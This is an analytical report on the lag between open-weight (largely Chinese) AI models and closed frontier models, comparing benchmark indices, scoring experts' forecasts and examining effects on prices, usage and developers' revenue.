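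Dborin did not take the date very seriously. On 18 sets of scores from Artificial Analysis, the same measurement showed an average lag that stayed just under five months. Much of the improvement was in coding, where the lag had fallen to a month or two. According to scaling01, agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index in mid-2026, so progress on them could pull the lag on the whole index towards zero.

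The flat average has problems too. Four of the 18 sets are combined scores, including the Intelligence Index, so some results count twice. Others, such as MATH-500, are old tests that the best models have almost mastered. If testers stop running new open-weight models on an old test, the measured lag on that test grows by a month every month, whatever the models can do. This may explain some of the moderate increases Dborin found outside coding.

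The date of zero lag also depends heavily on which releases the line passes through. In yaroslavvb's figures for the same index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. A line from that peak to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was 2.2 months behind in April 2026, reaches zero in mid-September 2026. A line from the same peak to GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind in June, reaches zero in late March 2027, about half a year later.

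DeepSeek V4 Pro's place in this series depends on the index version. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave it 52 points and Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, 54, so V4 Pro set no record for open-weight models. On 16 June, six days before Dborin's post, Artificial Analysis (2026) re-weighted the index, which put V4 Pro ahead of Kimi K2.6, 44 to 43. V4 Pro then counted as a record, with the smallest lag in the series.

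The high starting point is doubtful as well. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 was only about three and a half months behind, and a line starting that low would have been almost flat. yaroslavvb cautions that the index ranks weak early models unreliably because it tests them on today's hard benchmarks. The index placed the small model Solar Mini above several stronger open-weight models of its time, so yaroslavvb had to remove Solar Mini by hand.

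### The position on the day

For a few weeks the forecast seemed to be coming true early. Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, scored 57 on the index. The lag was 37 days, counted from the release of Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. But Artificial Analysis had listed Fable 5 as unavailable in mid-June. Without it, the lag was only seven days, counted from the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Artificial Analysis placed one point below Fable 5.

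An open-weight flagship, Amazon's Ergo, arrived two days before the predicted date. But Raschka put it almost six months behind the frontier on the Progress Index, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best open-weight model, 93 days behind.

The Progress Index tends to give longer lags than the scale Dborin used. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, or 84 days behind when it was announced. Both figures are more than twice the 37 days on the Intelligence Index. The 93 days in December may therefore exaggerate how far the forecast missed. Measuring the miss exactly would require scores for the newest models on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis has since replaced.

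Every available scale still puts the best open-weight model below the frontier. One is SuperCLUE, a Chinese ranking that tests models on agentic coding, mathematics, long texts, following instructions and avoiding made-up answers. Its November results appear in HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026).

| Scale | Date | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index 4.3.2 | Late October | 55 | 58 |
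| Intelligence Index 5.0.1 | Late November | 47 | 65 |
| SuperCLUE | November | 61.5 | 73.6 |
| Progress Index | 3 December | 337 | 368 |

The forecast comes closest to succeeding in the October row. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks the model fourth, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it had overtaken GPT-6 Astra. Astra was one of the two models leading the index in early September, so closed models had probably passed Kimi's score less than two months before. But version 5 of the index came out days later, and Heute's *Claudes neues KI-Modell Fable 5.2 stürmt an die Spitze* gives Astra's score on it as 57 points, ten more than Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

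The lag did reach zero on some coding tests. In Moonshot AI's own results, reproduced by IT之家, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 51.7 on SWE Marathon, compared with 46.3 for the best closed model listed. On Program Bench, however, Kimi scores 31.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 65.0. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and 13th overall in Agent Arena, which ranks models based on real users' sessions with AI agents.

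So the prediction of zero was too low by about three months on the Progress Index, and probably by less on the index it was made for. Assuming that the average of just under five months would continue would have given a Progress Index figure almost two months too high.

### Half as long in each era

SemiAnalysis argued in August 2026 that no single trend line can cover the years since 2022, because tests go out of date and the gap moves in cycles. The gap widens when a leading company makes an advance and narrows as others work out how it was done. SemiAnalysis therefore divided the period into three eras, each with its own tests. Within each era, it set the best result on each test to 100, scaled the others accordingly and averaged the scores.

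It then measured how long open models took to catch up with the closed model that began each era, and found that this time halved from one era to the next. The 17 months in the table run from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Era | Tests | First closed model | First open-weight match | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
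| Reasoning | AIME, Humanity's Last Exam and others | o1 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic, other starting model | Same tests | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Another halving would cut the catch-up time in the next era to 2.4 months, or to three months if GPT-5.2 is the starting point. In the era after that, catching up would take about five or six weeks. Unlike Dborin's line, this one never reaches zero, but it soon falls below the roughly three months that Anson Ho thinks a follower needs just to train a model with a new idea.

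The halving of the catch-up time depends on which closed model marks the start of each era. SemiAnalysis starts the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because most experts do, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the firm's own tests. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time falls by only 29 per cent from the previous era.

The reasoning era is the bigger problem. Its 8.5 months are counted from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, but DeepSeek's original R1 had matched o1-preview on the Progress Index by January 2025, after 4.3 months. If the target is the full version of o1, the count should start in December 2024, and R1-0528 then took just under six months. Either way, the lag fell sharply after the first era, from about 17 months to four to six, and has shown no clear trend since, at five to six months in the next era.

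Three data points are too few to show which reading is right. An exponential curve has two adjustable numbers, a starting value and a rate, so only one point is left to test it. The points are also uncertain. SemiAnalysis counted DeepSeek-V3 as a match for GPT-4o although it scored lower, 94.1 against 95.5, while in both of its agentic-era matches the open-weight model scored higher than its target.

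Catch-up times may also have shortened more because the whole industry sped up than because followers improved. Leading companies released a new frontier model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 in the third. Measured in these intervals, open-weight models took 2.4 releases to catch up with the first model of the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third (or 3.6 with GPT-5.2). By this measure, they were no faster to catch up in the third era than in the first.

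SemiAnalysis raises two objections of its own. Its staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on its tests. It also considers whether longer safety testing has delayed the release of closed models and made followers look faster, but thinks not, because GPT-4 came out 218 days after its training ended, while Fable 5 came out an estimated 114 days after Claude Mythos Preview finished training.

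The predicted date of the next halving depends on which model is chosen as the start of the fourth era. If it is Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, the trend implies that an open-weight model should have matched it by early July. Kimi K3 arrived later in July and still fell short of Mythos Preview's estimated score on the ECI.

### Lines that cross on one scale only

scaling01 compared Chinese and American models in July 2026 and got opposite answers from two scales. On the Intelligence Index, Chinese models were 2.9 months behind on the fitted trend and would overtake American ones in late 2027. On the ECI they were 6.1 months behind and would never catch up.

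The Intelligence Index runs from 0 to 100, so scaling01 fitted an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top. On such a scale, the gap in points can shrink even when the lag in time is constant. Suppose one group of models always trails another by six months, and each group's ratio of points won to points missed grows 2.7-fold a year. The follower scores 38 when the leader scores 50, 85 when the leader scores 90, and 97 when the leader scores 98. The gap shrinks from 12 points to about one, although the follower is still six months behind.

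Near the ceiling, lags measured in months also become more sensitive to small errors. In this example, a one-point error shifts the follower's lag by about two weeks when the leader scores 50, but by four or five months when the leader scores 98.

However, the leaders scored about 60 on the Intelligence Index in July, so the ceiling explains little of the catch-up until then. To check this, scaling01 stretched the scale to remove the compression and found that Moonshot AI and Z.ai had still improved faster at their peak than the American companies. The ceiling matters more for a forecast that runs to late 2027, when the leaders would be closer to it.

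On the stretched scale, the curves become straight lines, and two straight lines that aren't parallel always cross somewhere. The crossing date depends on the difference between two uncertain slopes, which can change sign with a few new releases or a different choice of tests. scaling01 doubts the crossover for a similar reason, considering the Intelligence Index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general ability.

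The ECI has no ceiling, and the American line stays ahead on it. But single estimates strongly affect the trends here too. Anthropic's models gain 25 ECI points a year if Mythos Preview is included at its estimated score, and 18 if it isn't.

### Has an open-weight model reached 161?

scaling01 also made a forecast that names a level and a date. Epoch AI had not scored Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted Anthropic's own version of the index and estimated its ECI at 161. The trend line for Chinese models reaches that score on 7 March 2027, with a 90 per cent range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027.

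Trend lines for single companies give earlier dates: 23 December for Moonshot AI and 31 December for Z.ai. The forecasts can't all be right, since China's best model is at least as good as Moonshot AI's best. scaling01 acknowledges that looking at the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, whose risky bets had paid off, may have biased the results.

The published range is also too narrow, because it treats the target as exactly 161, while the estimate for Mythos Preview runs from 158 to 166. At Moonshot AI's rate of 13.8 points a year, gaining those eight points would take seven months. Kimi K3's score also changed, from a preliminary 155.5 in July to 157.3 in Epoch AI's September data. At the same rate, Moonshot AI would reach 161 on 8 December if the projection starts from the July score, and on 22 October if it starts from the revised one. The revision is well within the margin of error,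 but it moves the date by almost seven weeks.

Kimi K3 did not reach 161 on either score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, is too new to appear in Epoch AI's September data, but fairly strong indirect evidence suggests it may have reached 161. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to match K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, so K3.1 Pro beats the older Fable 5 there, and scaling01 lists Fable 5 at 160 on the ECI. K3.1 Pro also scored 11 points more than Kimi K3 on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, whereas Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by only three points in July.

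Moonshot AI also reports that its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 per cent on ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks. CAISI had measured 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. Moonshot's figure needs independent confirmation because it is self-reported and surprisingly high for a model trained without cybersecurity data.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's ECI will probably be lower than these comparisons imply. scaling01 used Kimi K3's Intelligence Index result to predict an ECI of 158.3, which was higher than both of the scores that followed. Kimi K3 also did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, which counts towards the ECI. Kimi K3.1 Pro still looks weak on hard academic questions, scoring 39.4 on HLE-Diamond against 55.1 for Fable 5.1.

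Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably within a few points of 161 and could be above it. If it is above, an open-weight model reached that level four months before the forecast's central date and almost two months before the start of its range, and the trend line was too pessimistic about open-weight models. Because the forecast gives a level as well as a date, a single new ECI score could settle much of this.

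### What a line through past lags leaves out

The method behind the December forecast gives a very different result on the ECI. A straight line through the release-day lags of Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 slopes upwards and reaches about eight months on 3 December 2026. All five were out when Dborin published. Adding Kimi K3, announced a month later, lowers the projected lag to seven months. Five or six points are too few for a serious forecast, and most trend lines drawn through flagship releases have the same problem.

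A straight line is the wrong shape for a lag that drops with each better open-weight release and grows in between. If open-weight developers matched the frontier every six months, and closed models moved ahead again at once, the lag would be zero on release days but would still average three months. The average could reach zero only if open-weight models were level or ahead all the time. Any falling trend line must therefore flatten out before reaching zero, unless open-weight developers take the lead.

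That would require them to do something new. In yaroslavvb's figures, the lag fell by roughly 0.4 months per month after its peak, so open-weight models made in one month the progress that had taken closed models about 1.4 months. Part of that speed comes from copying, and there is less to copy as the gap narrows. A line fitted to the years of catching up doesn't account for this.

The trend line also leaves out models that are finished but not yet released. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models, and that Kimi K3 would not have appeared to catch up if those models had been out. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were released in the first days of September and went to the top of the Intelligence Index.

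All three forecasts were also made before Anthropic's stronger defences against distillation in October and the American rule on rented chips in November. Either could delay the next open-weight flagship models.

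## What experts and company leaders predicted

Most experts and executives who discussed the gap in 2026 said how far behind other developers were at that moment. They or their audience often then treated that number as the time left before someone caught up. Most also meant the gap between China and the United States rather than the one between open and closed models.

### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

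In April 2023 a Google engineer posted a memo internally arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Bloomberg identified him as Luke Sernau, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023). Patel and Ahmad published the leaked text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023), but stressed that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

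Sernau thought open-source developers were winning. He wrote that Google's models still had a slight edge in quality, but the gap was "closing astonishingly quickly". In a copy of the memo posted by Rose Law Group, he reasoned that outsiders were doing things in weeks with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do in months with $10 million and 540 billion. He also argued that people would not pay for a restricted model if they had free, unrestricted alternatives.

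The memo gave no date, but open-weight models did not match GPT-4 until mid-2024, so it was wrong about the following year. Customers also kept paying OpenAI and Anthropic, which together earn about ten times as much as China's six leading AI companies combined, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Those six companies give away most of their best models.

In his July 2024 essay on open source, Mark Zuckerberg mainly argued for publishing models. According to Epoch AI, his arguments included privacy, outside scrutiny, and the help that the wider AI community would give in improving Meta's models. The last is a prediction of sorts, but too vague to score. Meta later lost its lead among open-weight developers. Lambert wrote that by February 2026 all the open models people were discussing came from China, whereas earlier ones had almost always been Meta's.

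Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that the gap might shrink if Llama 4 turned out to be both open and strong. Meta never released the weights of the largest Llama 4 model, so the condition was not met. The gap shrank anyway in January 2025 because DeepSeek released R1.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that before R1 came out, OpenAI told senior US officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. R1 arrived 4.3 months after o1-preview, which is within that range, but about a month and a half after the full version of o1.

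### Pessimism in Beijing

Some of the most cautious forecasts of 2026 came from Chinese developers. At a conference in Beijing on 10 January, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said that "our gap might still be widening", even though recent open releases had made some people think China had overtaken America. He then made a weaker claim, that the gap had not narrowed the way people imagined. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates his remarks.

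His reason was that most American models are closed. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes him as saying that the United States has many unreleased models. Public test scores can't confirm or refute that claim.

Evidence from released models is mixed on whether the gap is growing. CAISI judged in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and that the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the Intelligence Index showed a fairly steady gap over the same period. CAISI then rated GLM-5.2, released in June, as six months behind. That doesn't fit a widening gap, although two models are weak evidence of a trend.

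Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's work on Qwen, said at the same conference that the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years was less than 20 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. He said American companies had perhaps 10 to 100 times as much compute and spent a huge share of it on research into next-generation models. Alibaba used most of its own just to meet its delivery commitments.

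Lin's forecast comes due between January 2029 and January 2031, but testing it requires a definition of overtaking. In July, Kimi K3 ranked first for front-end coding on Arena, ahead of the best models from both American companies, but nobody took that to settle the question. Even a clear Chinese lead would not prove Lin wrong, because he gave overtaking a 20 per cent chance.

### Perpetual catch-up

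Lambert made the clearest forecast about open weights. In February 2026 he wrote that by far the most likely outcome was that the best open models would stay six to nine months behind closed ones. Closed models would keep making new kinds of valuable work possible, and open models would keep following. He thought open developers would need a fundamental innovation to win, such as a hundredfold cut in the cost of training.

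Lambert's prediction was partly consistent with the ECI. The lag on that index was within his range for about two thirds of the time between Kimi K2.6 in April and Kimi K3 in July, but Kimi K3 then reduced it to less than six months. Lags on the Progress Index have been even shorter. Lambert was right to name coding as the field where open models would stay close, as Kimi K3.1 Pro later beat every closed model in Amazon's comparison on DeepSWE.

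Lambert revised his estimate within days of Kimi K3's announcement, writing in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the gap had shrunk from the debated six to nine months to "say 3-5 months". He also thought most people should raise their estimate of the chance that China would take the lead outright. Kimi K3 came close to the frontier through steady work on data, algorithms and architecture, which a company can repeat more easily than the early switch to reasoning models that had helped DeepSeek-R1.

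The new range has been more accurate than the old one, although the lag on the Progress Index was below three months for most of November.

In April, Anson Ho of Epoch AI wrote that the gap between American and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. He made no such forecast for open-weight models, because their lag also depends on which companies choose to publish their weights, and he considered that even harder to predict than compute.

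His forecast for China runs until 2028 or 2029, and "much" is open to interpretation. The release-day lag on the ECI fell by only 20 days between Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3, which fits his forecast. On the Progress Index, it fell by a third between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### When China would match Mythos

Anthropic's launch of Claude Mythos Preview in April led to several forecasts of when a Chinese model would be as good at hacking. Chris McGuire argued in *China's own Mythos is coming* (Financial Times) that China's best models were about seven months behind, "potentially slightly more", and that America therefore had seven months to strengthen its digital infrastructure. His estimate implied that a Chinese model would match Mythos around November 2026.

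Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 5 May that he "would guess" other AI labs were one to three months behind Anthropic and that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*). He was talking about cyberattacks, and he treated the estimate as roughly the time left to fix the tens of thousands of software flaws that Mythos had found.

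Amodei's guess became firmer as others repeated it. China Books Review's *Before parity* says he believes that both Chinese and open-source developers will be able to replicate Mythos within six to twelve months. In the remarks Lichtenberg quotes, Amodei mentioned only Chinese models and described how far behind they were, not when they would catch up. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* compares his estimate with Kimi K3, which came out ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure hacking. On ExploitBench, which does, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent.

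Better evidence came from later models. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 less than four months after Amodei spoke, and it came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in both Z.ai's results and Anthropic's tests. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro almost exactly six months after his remarks and reported a score of 74.7 per cent on the same benchmark. If that figure is accurate, a Chinese model passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench at the short end of Amodei's range and in the month that McGuire's estimate implied.

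Chinese models may still be well behind on multi-stage attacks. Irregular rated GLM-5.3 equal to a closed model from December 2025. The later end of Amodei's forecast, May 2027, may prove more accurate for these attacks.

His guess about American rivals was too long, at least for OpenAI. Lichtenberg notes that GPT-5.5, which was already out, had done almost as well as Mythos in a British test of a complete attack.

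### Weeks in July, nine months in November

In early July, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 days later, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were still better, so the claim held in its strict sense, but Kimi K3 came much closer to the frontier than the claim suggested.

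Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, took the opposite view in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that the gap had closed from the conventional estimate of six to eight months to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted by Shen (2026) in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*.

That was true on the Intelligence Index, where Kimi K3 was at most 37 days behind. When Moonshot AI announced the model, it was 12 weeks behind on the Progress Index and 19 weeks behind on the ECI. It looked closer on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot AI chose. By scaling01's count, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

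Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that the US had lost its lead but that upcoming models such as GPT-6 could restore some of it, which they did within two months.

On 5 October Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by a record low of 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. His figure compares the best Chinese and American scores on one leaderboard, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4 (Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). Lea expected Chinese companies to gain market share but thought the industry might not make a profit until 2030.

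In late November Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if defences against distillation hold Chinese developers back further. The article attributes its starting estimate, a lag of three to six months, to Mozilla, but it names no forecaster and gives no date for the nine-month figure.

Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a Progress Index score that closed models first reached on 1 September 2026. Unless Artificial Analysis revises the scores, the lag on that index therefore can't reach nine months before June 2027, even if Chinese developers release nothing better until then.

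### The scorecard

A forecast can be scored only if it has a level, a scale and a date, and few of these have all three. An investor told Axios in July that open models would "eventually" handle 95 per cent of companies' queries, which no evidence can contradict because it has no date. The table shows where the forecasts stood in early December 2026.

| Forecaster and date | Interest | Subject | Claim | Result so far |
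|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sernau, April 2023 | Google engineer | Open models | Gap closing very fast | Wrong for the next year; no date given |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024 | Runs Meta, which was publishing Llama | Open models | Outside developers will improve Meta's models | Too vague to score |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Research organisation | Open models | Gap may shrink if Llama 4 is open and strong | Condition not met |
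| Tang, January 2026 | Founder of Z.ai | China | Gap may be widening | Can't be scored; rests on unreleased models |
| Lin, January 2026 | Led Qwen at Alibaba | China | Under 20% chance of overtaking in 3 to 5 years | Open until 2029–2031 |
| Lambert, February 2026 | Built open models at Ai2 | Open models | 6 to 9 months | Partly right on the ECI; too long on the Progress Index |
| Ho, April 2026 | Works at Epoch AI | China | Little narrowing in 2 to 3 years | Open until 2028–2029 |
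| McGuire, April 2026 | Called for urgent US defences | China | Match for Mythos in about 7 months | About right on ExploitBench; unproven on long attacks |
| Amodei, May 2026 | Runs Anthropic | China, cyber | 6 to 12 months behind | Short end about right on ExploitBench |
| Lambert, July 2026 | Advocate of open models | Open models and China | 3 to 5 months | Mostly right |
| Fedasiuk, July 2026 | Think-tank fellow | China | A matter of weeks | True on one index of three |
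| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | News outlet | China | Up to 9 months | Conditional; no date |

The forecasters' estimates didn't always serve their interests. Tang and Lin had products to promote but played down China's progress. Lambert wants open models to succeed, yet in February he estimated a longer lag than Mozilla did in September. Mozilla also promotes open models, and its technology chief described its report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months was close to Epoch AI's.

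People's interests show more clearly in how they used the estimates. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said America was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. He opposes broad regulation, and Axios's *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his position with that of Anthropic, which wants the government to be able to block unsafe frontier models. 80,000 Hours puts the Chinese lag at six and a half months, within Sacks's range, but uses that figure to argue that the United States has more room to slow down than he suggests, because China keeps up only with American help.

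## Prices, usage and revenue: what the lag does to frontier developers' market power

Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, many companies can host it, and competition between them pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Closed developers can then charge extra only for work that their newer models do better. A short lag should therefore hold down their prices and leave them little time to recover the cost of each advance. Prices did fall in 2026, and open-weight models took much of the traffic on some platforms, but Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third.

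### The most a closed model can charge

Suppose an open-weight model costs $1 per task and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Each failure costs the buyer $20 in staff time, which adds an average of $4 per task. A closed model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time halves that to $2, so the buyer gains by using it as long as it costs less than $3. If a failure costs only $2, the closed model is worth no more than $1.20. In general,

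highest premium = difference in success rate × cost of a failure

A firm that uses a model to sort customer emails can correct mistakes cheaply, so it has little reason to pay for a better model. A mistake in a bank's payment software can cost far more. Axios reported in July that companies were already moving to cheaper models, which can handle routine coding, summaries and customer service. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said such models could do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price.

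The premium for any one task also shrinks as models improve. When closed and open-weight models both succeed almost every time, their success rates barely differ, even if the open-weight model is still six months behind. Closed developers can keep charging extra only if their models become good at new tasks that open-weight models still often fail.

RedMonk, whose analysis @IT summarises, argues that buyers judge a model by whether it is good enough for practical use. It sets that standard at the level of the Claude Opus and ChatGPT models of November 2025, and thinks open-weight models caught up five to eight months later, in April 2026 or by July at the latest. A buyer who needs nothing better has little reason to care how far the frontier has moved since.

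### Recovering the cost of an advance

Let C be the cost of developing an advance and m the monthly margin it earns, meaning the extra income left after the cost of running the model. If that margin disappears when open-weight models catch up, the developer recovers its money only if

m × lag ≥ C

Strictly, the formula requires the catch-up time, which equals the lag as long as the delay stays constant. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical advance that costs $3 billion and earns $500 million a month.

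| Lag | Margin earned before open-weight models catch up | Profit or loss | Monthly margin needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $1.5 billion | −$1.5 billion | $1 billion |
| 6 months | $3 billion | 0 | $500 million |
| 12 months | $6 billion | +$3 billion | $250 million |

Releasing models more often doesn't raise the developer's profit unless each advance also becomes cheaper. With a six-month lag and a new advance every two months, the developer is three advances ahead and earns $1.5 billion a month, but it spends $3 billion every two months, so it still only breaks even.

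A closed rival can end the premium much sooner than an open-weight model can. If a closed rival matched the hypothetical advance after 51 days, the recent average interval between OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier releases, the developer would earn only about $850 million from it, whether the open-weight lag was three months or twelve. The open-weight lag limits what closed developers can charge as a group, and competition among them can push prices lower.

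Growing demand helps the developer. If usage doubles and the premium per task stays the same, the monthly margin doubles, so the developer earns as much from a three-month lag as it previously did from a six-month lag. The formula also underestimates the developer's earnings if some customers stay after an open-weight model has caught up.

More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. This fits the idea that developers have to recoup the cost of an advance quickly. But many customers may have moved from Anthropic's older models to its newer ones, so the figure doesn't show how soon they would otherwise have switched to an open-weight model.

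### How easily buyers can leave

Buyers may stay with a closed model because they have built their work around it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses this with a two-period mathematical model. In the first period, a developer sets its fee and decides how open its AI model will be, and another company adapts that AI model for its own users. A rival developer enters in the second period. The company has a reason to stay because its experience with the first AI model makes that model better suited to its product. If it can carry that experience over to the rival's AI model, the first developer finds it harder to keep the company as a customer. The analysis explains who switches when the rival enters, but it doesn't show how a longer or shorter lag would change the outcome, because the rival always enters in the second period.

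Openness doesn't automatically benefit the companies that build on a model either. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) cites earlier work in which partial openness leads the first companies that adapt a model to put less work into it, so that later adapters gain less from that work. Products are worse as a result, and developers, adapters and consumers are all worse off than with a fully closed model.

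The financial data company PitchBook estimates in *Anthropic* (2026) that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months, but it expects switching costs to last and protect Anthropic. Its main evidence is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had 54 per cent of the business coding market. Companies have built Claude Code into their systems for testing and releasing software, and a replacement model would not come with those connections. SemiAnalysis also says its staff prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work partly because of Anthropic's products.

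Usage data from 2025 suggests much weaker loyalty to individual models. The venture investor Tunguz (2025) examined figures from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Most models lost 60 to 70 per cent of their users within a month. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 40 to 50 per cent, compared with 25 to 35 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and the closed GPT-4o mini. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so a bank with a long contract and an approved supplier would probably switch more slowly.

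Hosting is less of an obstacle for open-weight models because customers aren't tied to the developer's own service. DeepSeek ran short of chips in November and capped free users' daily usage, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports that more than 40 other providers were offering DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model on OpenRouter around that time.

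### Large open-weight models are not always cheap

Open-weight models sell at two very different price levels. In July, Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $15 per million output tokens, according to News Anyway. RedMonk said it cost about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro also costs half as much as its closed rival, Claude Opus 5.5, TechCentral.ie reports.

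Smaller open-weight models cost far less. The table's October prices come from Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026), and the GLM-5.3 Flash price comes from Fortune (2026).

| Model | Weights | Input price per million tokens | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4.00 | October 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | July 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2.00 | October 2026 |
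| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | $0.15 | October 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Open | $0.15 | August 2026 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was therefore cheaper in October than Kimi K3 had been in July. A very large model is expensive to run whether or not its developer has published the weights. In July, Tunguz compared prices for a typical mix of nine input tokens to one output token and found that the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.2. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.2.

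Prices per token can also mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. OhmyNews reports that Alibaba cut the tokens Qwen4-Max uses per attempt by almost half, and that the model's cost per task fell by 58 per cent.

Closed developers have also cut their prices. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80 per cent in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September. According to TechCentral.ie, the research company Morningstar calculates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance has fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents.

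Developers may have cut prices without losing market power, because the models have also become cheaper to run. Tunguz notes that OpenAI halved its running costs. If that saving applied to the model whose price fell by 80%, OpenAI's margin on each token still shrank. Open-weight models are one plausible cause, but OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic and Google.

### Whose usage the 63 per cent covers

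The most quoted sign that buyers are switching comes only from companies' use of OpenRouter, where Chinese models' share rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026. The two figures probably come from different calculations.

The lower figure matches one from CNBC. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that CNBC put Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter at 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025. The share had reached a weekly peak of 46 per cent by 7 July 2026, when CNBC published its figures. The 63 per cent is an estimate by the financial site GuruFocus for the first week of July, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Bloomberg's figure was about 60 per cent. The share clearly rose steeply, but if CNBC's method is the better one, it rose by less than the popular comparison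 implies.

Other measures cover different users.

| Whose usage | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
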